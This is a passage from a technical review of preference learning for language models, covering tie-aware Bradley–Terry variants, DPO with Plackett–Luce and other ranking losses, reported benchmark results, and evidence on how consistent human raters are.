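Two older models give the tie a probability of its own. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed in 1967 that a rater can't perceive very small differences and reports a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. If the threshold is log ν, the formulas are

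P(A preferred) = worth(A) / (worth(A) + ν × worth(B))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × worth(A) × worth(B) / [(worth(A) + ν × worth(B)) × (worth(B) + ν × worth(A))]

Roger Davidson objected in 1970 that this breaks Luce's rule, because the odds between the two clear verdicts no longer equal the ratio of the worths. He kept the rule and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of the clear verdicts:

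P(A preferred) = worth(A) / (worth(A) + worth(B) + 2ν√(worth(A) × worth(B)))

P(tie) = 2ν√(worth(A) × worth(B)) / (the same denominator)

Both formulas are as cheap as Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which means ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. A developer could instead fit ν along with the rewards. With these values, and worths of 4 for A and 2 for B, the two models predict:

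| Rater | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | Fitted odds, ties dropped | Fitted odds, half-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 0.400 | 0.457 | 0.143 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Davidson | 0.343 | 0.485 | 0.172 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The true odds are 2 to 1. Whether dropping ties does any harm therefore depends on why raters tie. A Davidson rater ties without favouring either side, so the remaining verdicts still have the correct odds. A Rao–Kupper rater ties unless one response seems clearly better, which removes a larger share of B's wins than of A's. If a developer drops the ties from all three pairs in the running example, the Rao–Kupper rater's remaining verdicts give worths of about 7.6, 2.8 and 1, and the language model in the earlier examples would write A 67 per cent of the time instead of 57.

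A developer can test which account fits better by giving raters some pairs twice, once with ties allowed and once without. If the verdicts other than ties split more unevenly when ties are allowed, the raters are probably using a threshold.

Half-labels shrink the gaps for both raters, but for the Davidson rater with ν = 1 they do so evenly, turning worths of 4, 2 and 1 into 2, 1.4 and 1. In other words, every reward is half what it should be. The reason is that Davidson's formulas then simplify to

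P(A preferred) = σ(d/2)² and P(tie) = 2 × σ(d/2) × σ(−d/2)

This version of Davidson's model behaves as if the rater compared A and B twice, each time with half the usual gap in reward, and reported a tie when the results differed. Half-labels count a tie as half a win for each side and a clear verdict as one win. Apart from a constant, Davidson's loss is therefore twice the half-label loss with the rewards halved. In DPO, halving the rewards means halving β, so a developer who wants this version can use an ordinary pairwise loss with half-labels and adjust β.

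Chen and colleagues tested ties in DPO on translation and summarising. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic quality score ranked them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they trained a model with DPO first and counted each prompt's pair with the smallest reward gap as a tie. Adding the tied pairs worsened the results of ordinary DPO, which still labelled one response in each pair as the winner. With the Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses, adding them did not reduce quality and kept the model closer to the reference model.

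The experiment shows that a tie-aware loss can make ties harmless, but not that ties improve the model. The ties came from automatic scores rather than from people who said they had no preference, so we can't tell from the results which formula describes human ties.

More recently, *Reward Lightning* (2026) used a tie-aware loss to train a reward model for generated video, on the grounds that plain Bradley–Terry often gives tied pairs a sizeable gap in reward. It set the tie parameter to 5, which in Rao and Kupper's formula would make equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time.

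*EmoPrefer* (2025), which ranks models by how well they describe emotions, uses a simpler formula with a constant in the denominator:

P(A preferred) = worth(A) / (worth(A) + worth(B) + constant)

The probability of a tie is the constant divided by the same denominator. When there is no tie, the odds of one output beating the other are still the ratio of their worths, but the overall level of the worths now matters too. With a constant of 6, worths of 4 and 2 give a tie half the time, while worths of 40 and 20 give one only 9 per cent of the time. In a reward model, this would mean that raters tie two bad answers more often than two good ones with the same gap in reward, which seems a strange assumption to make without evidence.

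All these formulas describe pairs, and a ranking with ties restricts the rater more than separate comparisons do. A rater with a threshold may find A and B equal, B and C equal, but A better than C. Those answers are sensible, but no ranking can express them, so the rater has to break one of the ties or put all three responses level. Plackett–Luce can handle ties in longer lists by adding up the probabilities of all the orders the tied responses could have had, as it does for a rater who names only the worst response. When the list has only two responses, this gives a tie probability 1, which has the same effect on the rewards as dropping it.

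## How can a language model be trained on rankings without a reward model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model because it computes each response's reward from the probability the language model gives that response. Any ranking loss that depends only on rewards, including the Plackett–Luce loss, can therefore train the language model directly.

### Rewards from probabilities

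Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual training objective, with its penalty for moving away from the reference model. The language model that maximises it gives each response the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z(x) is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Solving the equation for the reward gives

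r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward is therefore β times the logarithm of a ratio of two easily computed probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose again that the reference model writes only A, B and C, each with probability 1/3, and that β is 1. The ideal model writes them with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the ratios to the reference probabilities are 12/7, 6/7 and 3/7. Multiplying these ratios by Z, which is 7/3, gives back the worths of 4, 2 and 1.

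The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z(x) cancels. DPO then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the model's rewards rank the pair incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

### The loss for a ranked list

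The prompt term cancels in Plackett–Luce for the same reason. Write v(y) for the worth without that term:

v(y) = (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β

The full worth of each response is v(y) times Z(x)^β, and this factor is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels from each choice. In the example, the chance that A ranks first is (12/7) / (12/7 + 6/7 + 3/7), which is 4/7, as before. The loss for a ranking y1 to yK is

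loss = −sum over i = 1 to K − 1 of log[v(yi) / (v(yi) + … + v(yK))]

Training usually starts from the reference model, so every v is 1 at first and all orders are equally likely. Each update requires the trained model's probability for each of the K responses. The reference model doesn't change, so its probabilities need to be computed only once.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, replacing rewards with log-ratios still allows any preferences that the Plackett–Luce model can describe. For any reward function, there is a language model whose log-ratios differ from the rewards only by a constant for each prompt.

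With a small β, modest gaps in reward require large changes in probability. If β is 0.1, the odds of writing A rather than C must rise by a factor of 4 to the power 10, or about a million, before A's worth is four times C's. The change per word is small, however. If both responses are 300 words long, it is enough to make each word of A about 2 per cent more likely and each word of C about 2 per cent less likely.

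Because of this cancellation, the loss doesn't change when training halves the probabilities of all the responses on a list, since every v changes by the same factor. Such a shift is harmless in a reward model, but in a language model the lost probability has to go to other texts, which no rater has seen and which may be worse.

### Hinge losses and softmax losses

Some methods drop the model of the rater. RRHF, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, compares all the pairs in a list that a reward model has ranked. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, describe its loss as a pairwise hinge loss. A typical hinge loss for one pair is

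loss = max(0, 1 − (score of preferred − score of rejected))

The hinge loss falls linearly as the preferred response's lead grows, and is zero once the lead reaches 1. With unlimited comparisons of A and B, the loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1 whether raters prefer A 51 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. The gap therefore shows which response most raters prefer, but not how large that majority is.

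Preference ranking optimization (PRO; Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the likelihood of the whole ranking. Liu and colleagues treat it as the same method as DPO with Plackett–Luce.

If the list has one winner and the rest are unranked, only the first term of the Plackett–Luce loss remains, which is a softmax loss. Ziegler and colleagues used the same loss for best-of-four choices, but here the log-ratio serves as the reward. If A, B and C have current worths of 4, 2 and 1 and A wins, the loss pushes A's reward up by 0.43, B's down by 0.29 and C's down by 0.14. B's reward falls more than C's because B was more likely to win.

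*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to teach models to follow instructions with many requirements. The winner is a response to the full instruction. To produce losers, the researchers remove or reverse one or more of the subjective requirements, such as an encouraging tone, and have a language model answer the altered instruction. The way the responses are produced therefore determines the winner, so Plackett–Luce doesn't describe anyone's judgement here. They report that using more losers helped. Their final models also went through reinforcement learning on requirements that a program can check, so the overall benchmark scores don't measure the effect of the softmax loss alone.

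### Weighting pairs by position and score

Liu and colleagues, at Google, object that most losses use only the order of the responses. Scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give the same ranking as scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the second set hardly separates the responses. Their own method, LiPO-λ, comes from research on ranking search results. It adds up the DPO loss over all pairs, but multiplies each pair's loss by

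weight = |2^s(i) − 2^s(j)| × |1/log(1 + place of i) − 1/log(1 + place of j)|

Here s is a response's score between 0 and 1, and its place is where the language model currently ranks it. The weight measures how much a standard metric for search results would change if the two responses swapped places.

In the main experiments, s is the average probability, according to a reward model, that the response beats the others on its list, counting a comparison with itself as one half. If A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, their scores are 0.66, 0.50 and 0.34. The weights also depend on how the language model currently ranks the responses, so they change during training. If it already ranks them correctly, the pair A and C gets about eight times as much weight as the pair B and C, and the pair A and B gets about three times as much as B and C. If it has the order backwards, B and C gets more weight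 than A and B.

The researchers trained a 770-million-parameter model on lists of eight responses, which an 11-billion-parameter reward model had compared in pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the datasets' reference answers, as judged by either the same reward model or Google's PaLM 2.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
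|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, weighted by score | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| DPO, Plackett–Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The Plackett–Luce loss did no better than the all-pairs loss, which fits the small difference in precision that theory predicts when raters follow the Plackett–Luce model. Most of the losses gave better results with lists of more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew longer.

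The softmax loss in this table differs from the one with a single winner because it trains the model to match worths to the scores themselves. In the running example, the target worths would be about 1.9, 1.5 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1. This difference may explain part of the loss's poor result. Liu and colleagues say that this loss suits data in which most items score zero, such as clicks on search results.

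Using the reward model as the judge somewhat favours LiPO-λ, the only one of the three leading methods trained on that model's scores as well as its rankings. But human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. When they chose the best of three summaries, they picked LiPO-λ 40 per cent of the time, all pairs 19 per cent and Plackett–Luce 16 per cent. For dialogue, the figures were 27, 20 and 20 per cent. In the remaining cases there was no single winner.

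### Separating high-ranked from low-ranked responses

In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) train the language model to distinguish a group of mostly high-ranked responses from a group of mostly low-ranked ones. The loss estimates an f-divergence between the two groups. F-divergences are a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, and include the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

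A response in place i joins the high group with a weight proportional to K − i. Each response below it then joins the low group with a weight proportional to the distance between their places. For the ranking A, B, C, the version based on total variation, another f-divergence, simplifies to

loss = ½ × [−(2/3) σ(r(A)) − (1/9) σ(r(B)) + (7/9) σ(r(C))]

where r is β times the log-ratio, without the prompt term. B belongs to both groups, and its two contributions almost cancel. Each reward enters the formula separately, so the level of each response's probability matters as well as the gaps between them.

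The method assumes, unusually, that a fixed utility determines every ranking and that the rater never makes a mistake. The only randomness is in which responses appear on the list. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the ideal rewards never contradict the order of the utilities. However, the gaps between rewards mean something different from those in Plackett–Luce. In the version based on reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, with two responses per list, a response's reward is the log-odds that it beats a randomly drawn response. A response that beats 80 per cent of the others therefore gets a reward of 1.39, however narrowly it beats them.

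The total-variation version guarantees even less. With unlimited data, its loss is lowest when the reward is infinite for every response that belongs more to the high group and minus infinity for every other response. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows ties, but it loses the order within each group. In practice, training stops long before rewards reach these extremes.

This version nevertheless did best in most of the tests of generated text. The researchers took base models with no instruction training and trained them on rankings of five responses. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each trained model's answers with those of its base model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

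| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| Mallows-RMJ | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| DPO, Plackett–Luce | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |

The training set had only 1,675 prompts, and all the methods used the same learning rate and a β of 0.1. Losses with different slopes may need different settings, so the settings could explain some of the differences between methods. The percentages are also not corrected for length.

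### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng call their general method Ranked Choice Preference Optimization. It takes any ranking model whose probabilities depend only on rewards, replaces each reward with the log-ratio from DPO, and maximises the likelihood. They tested Plackett–Luce and Mallows-RMJ, in which the chance of picking a response depends only on its place in a central ranking.

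The researchers started from three instruction-trained models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked them with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. For DPO, they trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, which would exaggerate the gaps between worths if the scores contained random errors. For the new methods, they used the same rankings, cut to the top one or two places.

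AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4-Turbo. It reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for differences in the length of answers. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical prompts with those of an older GPT-4. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge for both. The results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, were:

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
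|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| RRHF | 31.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| DPO, best against worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| SimPO | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 |
| Plackett–Luce, best only | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, top 2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best against worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best only | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
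| Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that divides a response's log-probability by its length and needs no reference model. Two other methods, RRHF and SLiC-HF, have the same two AlpacaEval scores, so one of those results may be a copying error.

The paper highlights that Mallows-RMJ beats the strongest method outside its framework by 19.5 points in raw win rate. That comparison excludes DPO and SimPO because they count as special cases of the framework. Mallows-RMJ beats DPO by 12.8 points.

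About two thirds of that lead doesn't come from richer rankings. With the same best-against-worst pairs, switching from the DPO loss to Mallows-RMJ raises the raw win rate by 8.5 points. Plackett–Luce gains 7.8 points over DPO from best-only choices. These contain less judgement than the DPO pairs because they don't identify the worst response, but they let the model train on all five texts. Adding the second-place choice makes Plackett–Luce slightly worse and Mallows-RMJ slightly better, and both changes are small compared with the margin of error.

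Training on lists of five responses took 3.5 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for pairs, and ranking more of each list added no time. Mallows-RMJ with the top two needed about 40 per cent of the training data to match DPO trained on all of it.

### Why more ordering did not help

With five responses, Tang and Feng varied how many places the ranking filled. Ordering four of five responses gives a full ranking.

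| Places ordered, Mallows-RMJ | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

The researchers suggest that the lower places are harder to tell apart and therefore add noise. Another possible explanation is the RMJ distance, which reduces a full ranking to comparisons between neighbours. The winner is then never compared with the worst three responses, although it is compared with them when only the best response is chosen. The researchers did not run this test with Plackett–Luce, which keeps the winner's comparisons however long the ranking is.

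Haldar and colleagues found that longer rankings helped both Plackett–Luce and the total-variation loss on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They increased the number of responses along with the number of places, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Tang and Feng also generally got better results with three or five responses than with two. Haldar and colleagues also discarded every list with a tie or with neighbouring scores less than 0.5 apart, which left 2,279 of 3,854 complete lists. Their five responses came from generators of different strength, and the weakest one's response was last about 80 per cent of the time before this filtering. Lower places are more reliable in such data than in a list of five similar answers from one model.

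### Why all pairs did so badly

DPO on all pairs had a length-controlled win rate 8.2 points lower than DPO on one pair per prompt, but Liu and colleagues found that using all the pairs worked better than sampling one pair at a time.

The training times suggest a reason. Ranking the top two of five responses implies seven comparisons, and training on them took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5, almost eight times as long. Tang and Feng therefore probably treated each comparison as a separate example. Each of the top two responses would then appear in four examples, and this kind of repetition made OpenAI's reward model overfit. Liu and colleagues instead calculated one loss for the whole list.

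Haldar and colleagues gave pairwise DPO and Plackett–Luce the same number of updates, processing ten pairs for every ranking of five. They measured how well each trained model's probabilities reproduced the order of responses to new prompts, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Plackett–Luce scored 0.113 and pairwise DPO 0.100 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The scores were 0.047 and 0.042 at 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.453 and 0.448 at 7 billion. Tang and Feng's poor result with all pairs is therefore more likely to be due to how they processed the pairs than to a weakness of splitting rankings into pairs.

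### Longer answers and different judges

The ranked methods compare much better with DPO on raw win rates than on length-controlled ones. For Llama-3-8B, Mallows-RMJ with the top two leads DPO by 12.8 points on raw win rate but by only 0.7 on length-controlled win rate, which is within the margin of error. Plackett–Luce with the top two leads DPO by 7.5 points on raw win rate but trails it by 1.1 when length is controlled. The ranked methods probably trained the model to write longer answers, which the judge chose more often.

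On Gemma-2-9B, Mallows-RMJ with the top two again has a higher raw win rate than DPO (59.8 to 56.1 per cent) but a lower length-controlled win rate (55.6 to 58.0 per cent). The ranked method compares best with DPO on Mistral-7B, where it leads on both raw win rate (37.6 to 19.9 per cent) and length-controlled win rate (29.6 to 23.3 per cent), although the two are level on Arena-Hard.

The results also depend on the judge. When Tang and Feng repeated the Arena-Hard test of the Llama models with GPT-5-mini as judge, DPO won 25.9 per cent of comparisons and Mallows-RMJ with the top two won 25.8. The two highest scores went to methods that train on pairs: Mallows-RMJ on best-against-worst pairs, with 27.4, and SimPO, with 27.2. For Gemma, the ranked method still led DPO slightly, 51.0 to 49.4, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

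### Rankings made by people

Tang and Feng, and Haldar and colleagues, used rankings from the same family of reward models. These experiments are useful for testing whether a loss can pass on a reward model's preferences. They can't show which model of ranking describes people best, because a reward model doesn't tire or make a new choice for each place in the ranking, as a person might. A developer who needs a reward model to produce the rankings also still depends on one, even if the final training step doesn't use it.

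Liu and colleagues ran a small test with human rankings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, using about 2,600 training prompts with exactly three ranked responses each. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ won 27.1 per cent of comparisons with the reference answers, the all-pairs method won 25.5 per cent and Plackett–Luce won 23.5 per cent. The test set had only 155 prompts, so the best method won on fewer than six more prompts than the worst.

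LiPO-λ is also less justified when people rank the outputs without scoring them. The scores then depend only on each output's place in the ranking, so pairs further apart get more weight. This biases the rewards if raters follow the Plackett–Luce model.

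## How consistent are human raters, and can a ranking show it?

Plackett–Luce and its rivals all allow a rater to put A above B today and B above A tomorrow, provided the changes follow a fixed pattern of chance. Whether real raters behave like this depends on how consistent they are, which can mean four different things:

- Repeatability: a rater gives the same answer when the same question comes up again.
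- Transitivity: a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Agreement: different raters give the same answer.
- Stability: the answer stays the same when the list contains other responses, or when the question takes another form, such as a score instead of a choice.

A rater who always prefers the shorter response is repeatable and transitive, but may agree with nobody else. A single ranking can't reveal any of the four kinds of consistency. Transitivity is a special case because the format forces every ranking to be transitive, whatever the rater thinks.

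### How often people repeat themselves

Even an ideal rater often changes their mind about close calls. If A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, a Bradley–Terry rater who compares A and B twice has only a 56 per cent chance of choosing the same one both times. For A and C, the chance is 68 per cent. A Plackett–Luce rater who ranks all three twice has about a 25 per cent chance of giving the same ranking.

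In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 57 to 79 per cent. Choices people had marked as slight preferences were less stable, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response much better.

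Scores can be unstable too. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that people scored from 1 to 100. They looked for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once, and in 136 of 683 cases the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classify such cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion but have to enter something.

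Repeat tests are an imperfect measure of consistency because a rater who recognises a pair may simply repeat the earlier answer. For this reason, *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, did not test whether its human annotators favoured one position on the screen. A long delay and a reversed order reduce the problem. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both when it asked people how similar two responses were. It also included pairs of identical responses to check for carelessness, and annotators gave these the top score in 46 of 48 cases. Such checks are a better test of attention than of preferences, which have no equally obvious right answer.

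### Transitivity when choices vary

A single cycle proves little about a rater whose choices vary, since chance alone produces one 17.8 per cent of the time in the running example. Statisticians therefore define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose a rater prefers A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) lists three conditions on how often the rater must then prefer A to C:

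- weak stochastic transitivity: at least half the time;
- moderate stochastic transitivity: at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates;
- strong stochastic transitivity: at least as often as the larger of the other two rates.

Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce, which give the same pair probabilities, require the strong form. So do the Mallows model and Thurstone's model with equal, independent errors. Mallows-RMJ only just meets the condition, since it gives every pair the same odds.

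Thurstone's model with unequal errors can violate the strong form. Suppose A and B are plain answers with average qualities of 1 and 0, and C is a divisive joke with an average quality of −0.2. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B, and 3 for C. A then beats B 92 per cent of the time and B beats C 53 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 65 per cent of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry worths fits these three rates, even though the rater isn't confused.

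*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under strong transitivity, the error in the estimated pair probabilities shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items. Under moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error stays above a fixed constant however many items there are. A developer who assumes only a weaker form therefore needs many comparisons of each pair, which preference datasets rarely contain.

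### Why a ranking cannot contain a cycle

*ELSPR* (2025), a study of language models as judges, proposes two causes of cycles in both model and human judgments. Responses may be so close in quality that each verdict is nearly a guess, or they may differ in several respects that favor different responses.

Suppose a rater compares responses in pairs on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers the one that wins on at least two of the three. Three responses rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity and C, A, B on brevity. A then beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. These preferences form a cycle, which the rater will repeat every time.

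When the same rater is asked for a ranking, the form accepts only an ordering, so the rater has to override one of the three preferences. If accuracy settles the matter, the ranking is always A, B, C, and collecting more rankings won't show that the rater prefers C to A when those two appear alone. The developer's data look perfectly transitive because the form can't record a cycle. The rater's conflict remains and may return when a user compares two answers side by side.

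Repeated rankings of the same responses can sometimes hint that a rater's preferences are cyclic. If a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A breaks the cycle at a different point each time, the rankings split evenly between A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A above B, B above C and C above A then each occur in two thirds of the rankings, which violates even weak stochastic transitivity.

However, rankings can't show every pattern of paired choices. Every ranking satisfies either one or two of the statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so across any collection of rankings, the rates at which the three hold must add up to between 1 and 2. In the running example they add up to 1.53. With separate comparisons the total can be higher, and it is 3 for the rater who judges on three qualities. A total well above 2 shows that the rater's paired choices can't come from any mixture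 of orderings.

A total below 2 could also come from a rater who switches between several orderings, each of them transitive. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that such switching can make a language model's choices look cyclic. A person who cares about accuracy one day and brevity the next could produce the same pattern. Pooling the choices of several consistent people can also produce cycles, so a test of transitivity needs a record of who made each judgement.

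### How to find what the ranking hides

To look for cycles, a developer has to collect some pairwise comparisons separately, ideally from raters who also rank the same responses in a list. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) provides a test of whether two sets of comparisons share the same pair probabilities, without assuming Bradley–Terry or any form of transitivity. A difference would mean that people's paired choices don't predict how they rank lists.

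Asking a rater to compare the same pairs again shows whether a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) came from guessing or from conflicting criteria. A rater who guesses between near-equal responses produces a cycle one time and an ordering the next, while a rater with conflicting criteria repeats the same cycle. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* notes that some analysts treat cycles as a sign of an unreliable expert, but that check would penalise a rater who applies conflicting criteria consistently. The review describes an alternative that gives each item a worth in two dimensions, so that different qualities can decide different comparisons.

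Developers can use overlapping lists to test whether the other responses in a list affect how raters order a pair. One group of raters might rank A, B, C and D, and another A, B, E and F. Under Plackett–Luce, A should rank above B equally often in both groups. If A ranks above B 67 per cent of the time in one group and 57 per cent in the other, a developer needs about 370 rankings of each list to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few developers would collect that many for one prompt, but they could pool results across prompts, for instance by adding a near-copy of one response to some lists and not to others.

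### Cycle rates for models and for people

Most published cycle rates for long texts come from language models acting as judges. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, then asked three models to judge a sample. Each verdict was the majority of three attempts, which removes some random variation. The researchers tested a triple only when the first two verdicts formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. GPT-4o then violated transitivity, by preferring C over A, in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3 per cent. Random verdicts would produce a cycle in half of those triples, so all three models did far better than chance.

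These rates don't measure how often people's preferences form cycles, although the dataset consists of human judgements. About 70 per cent of the sample comes from a collection that infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. One comment counts as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Scores, like rankings, cannot form a cycle, so this part of the data would be transitive even if no individual voter's preferences were.

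*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier evidence that human preferences can be intransitive, but notes that there is no curated dataset of such preferences. Its own reference labels, which came from GPT-4o, had an intransitivity rate of 2 per cent. In its pairwise rankings, asking the LLM judge to reason before answering made the verdicts more accurate but produced more violations of transitivity. A low rate of intransitivity therefore doesn't prove good judgement, since a rater who always picks the longest response is never intransitive.

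### Scores and choices disagree

Raters change many of their answers when the form of the question changes. In the experiment in *Peering Through Preferences*, annotators' scores and comparisons disagreed for 58 per cent of 500 pairs, or more likely 59.4 per cent, since the paper's table of human judgements gives 59.4 and its table for GPT-3.5 gives 58. The annotators could also call two responses equal.

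Most of these disagreements are mild. In about 45 per cent of the pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two gave opposite winners in only 14.2 per cent. When both methods gave a winner, it was the same one about 66 per cent of the time, close to the 68 per cent in the repeat test over three days. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but much of the disagreement may be the variation that comes from asking the same question twice.

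The form of the question also affected which training method seemed better. The researchers used two reward models, one trained on comparisons and one on scores, to each pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results with a reference answer, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the model trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the results instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

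*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a closer match, with a correlation of 0.90 between annotators' preferences between two responses and the difference in the responses' helpfulness scores. When the scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of cases, which suggests that annotators comparing responses directly can detect differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

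Rewording a prompt can also change the score a person gives it. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. For prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7 per cent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a rewording of it at 0.

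### Do raters agree more when they compare?

Agreement between people depends heavily on whether they may report a tie. In a test described in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70 per cent of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5 per cent. On the rest, one group reported a tie and the other picked a winner. A ranking without ties would have forced a choice on those pairs, and some of those choices would have led to opposite verdicts. The raters for InstructGPT agreed at similar rates, between 73 and 77 per cent.

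Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared the two forms of question using the same people and items. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts per category. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition, and also compared 612 pairs per category on each quality. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking of 50 paintings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

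| Measure | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of the group | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Pairs on which an expert matched the group's ranking | 0.787 | 0.694 |

If the rankings had no ties, the first row would correspond to an average correlation between two experts of about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for scores. Each expert made about twelve times as many comparisons as scores, which alone would reduce random error. But Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal. Scores from 1 to 5 also leave many of the 50 paintings tied, so part of the difference may come from the coarse scale. The experts judged paintings, which people can take in at a glance, and compared them two at a time. These results don't establish whether ranking a list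 of long texts improves agreement as much.

### Order effects and fatigue

Direct evidence on how consistently people rank lists of texts is hard to find. In the closest studies, people compare pairs of texts or score texts one after another.

Position appears to have little effect when annotators compare two responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a difference of 5.1 per cent in favour of the response shown second. The researchers suggest that annotators may remember the later response better, or that stronger models may have written more of the responses in that position. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read, found no preference for either position. Annotators who re-read the responses agreed with others more often, while those who went back and forth between the two at least twice agreed less often, presumably because they were undecided.

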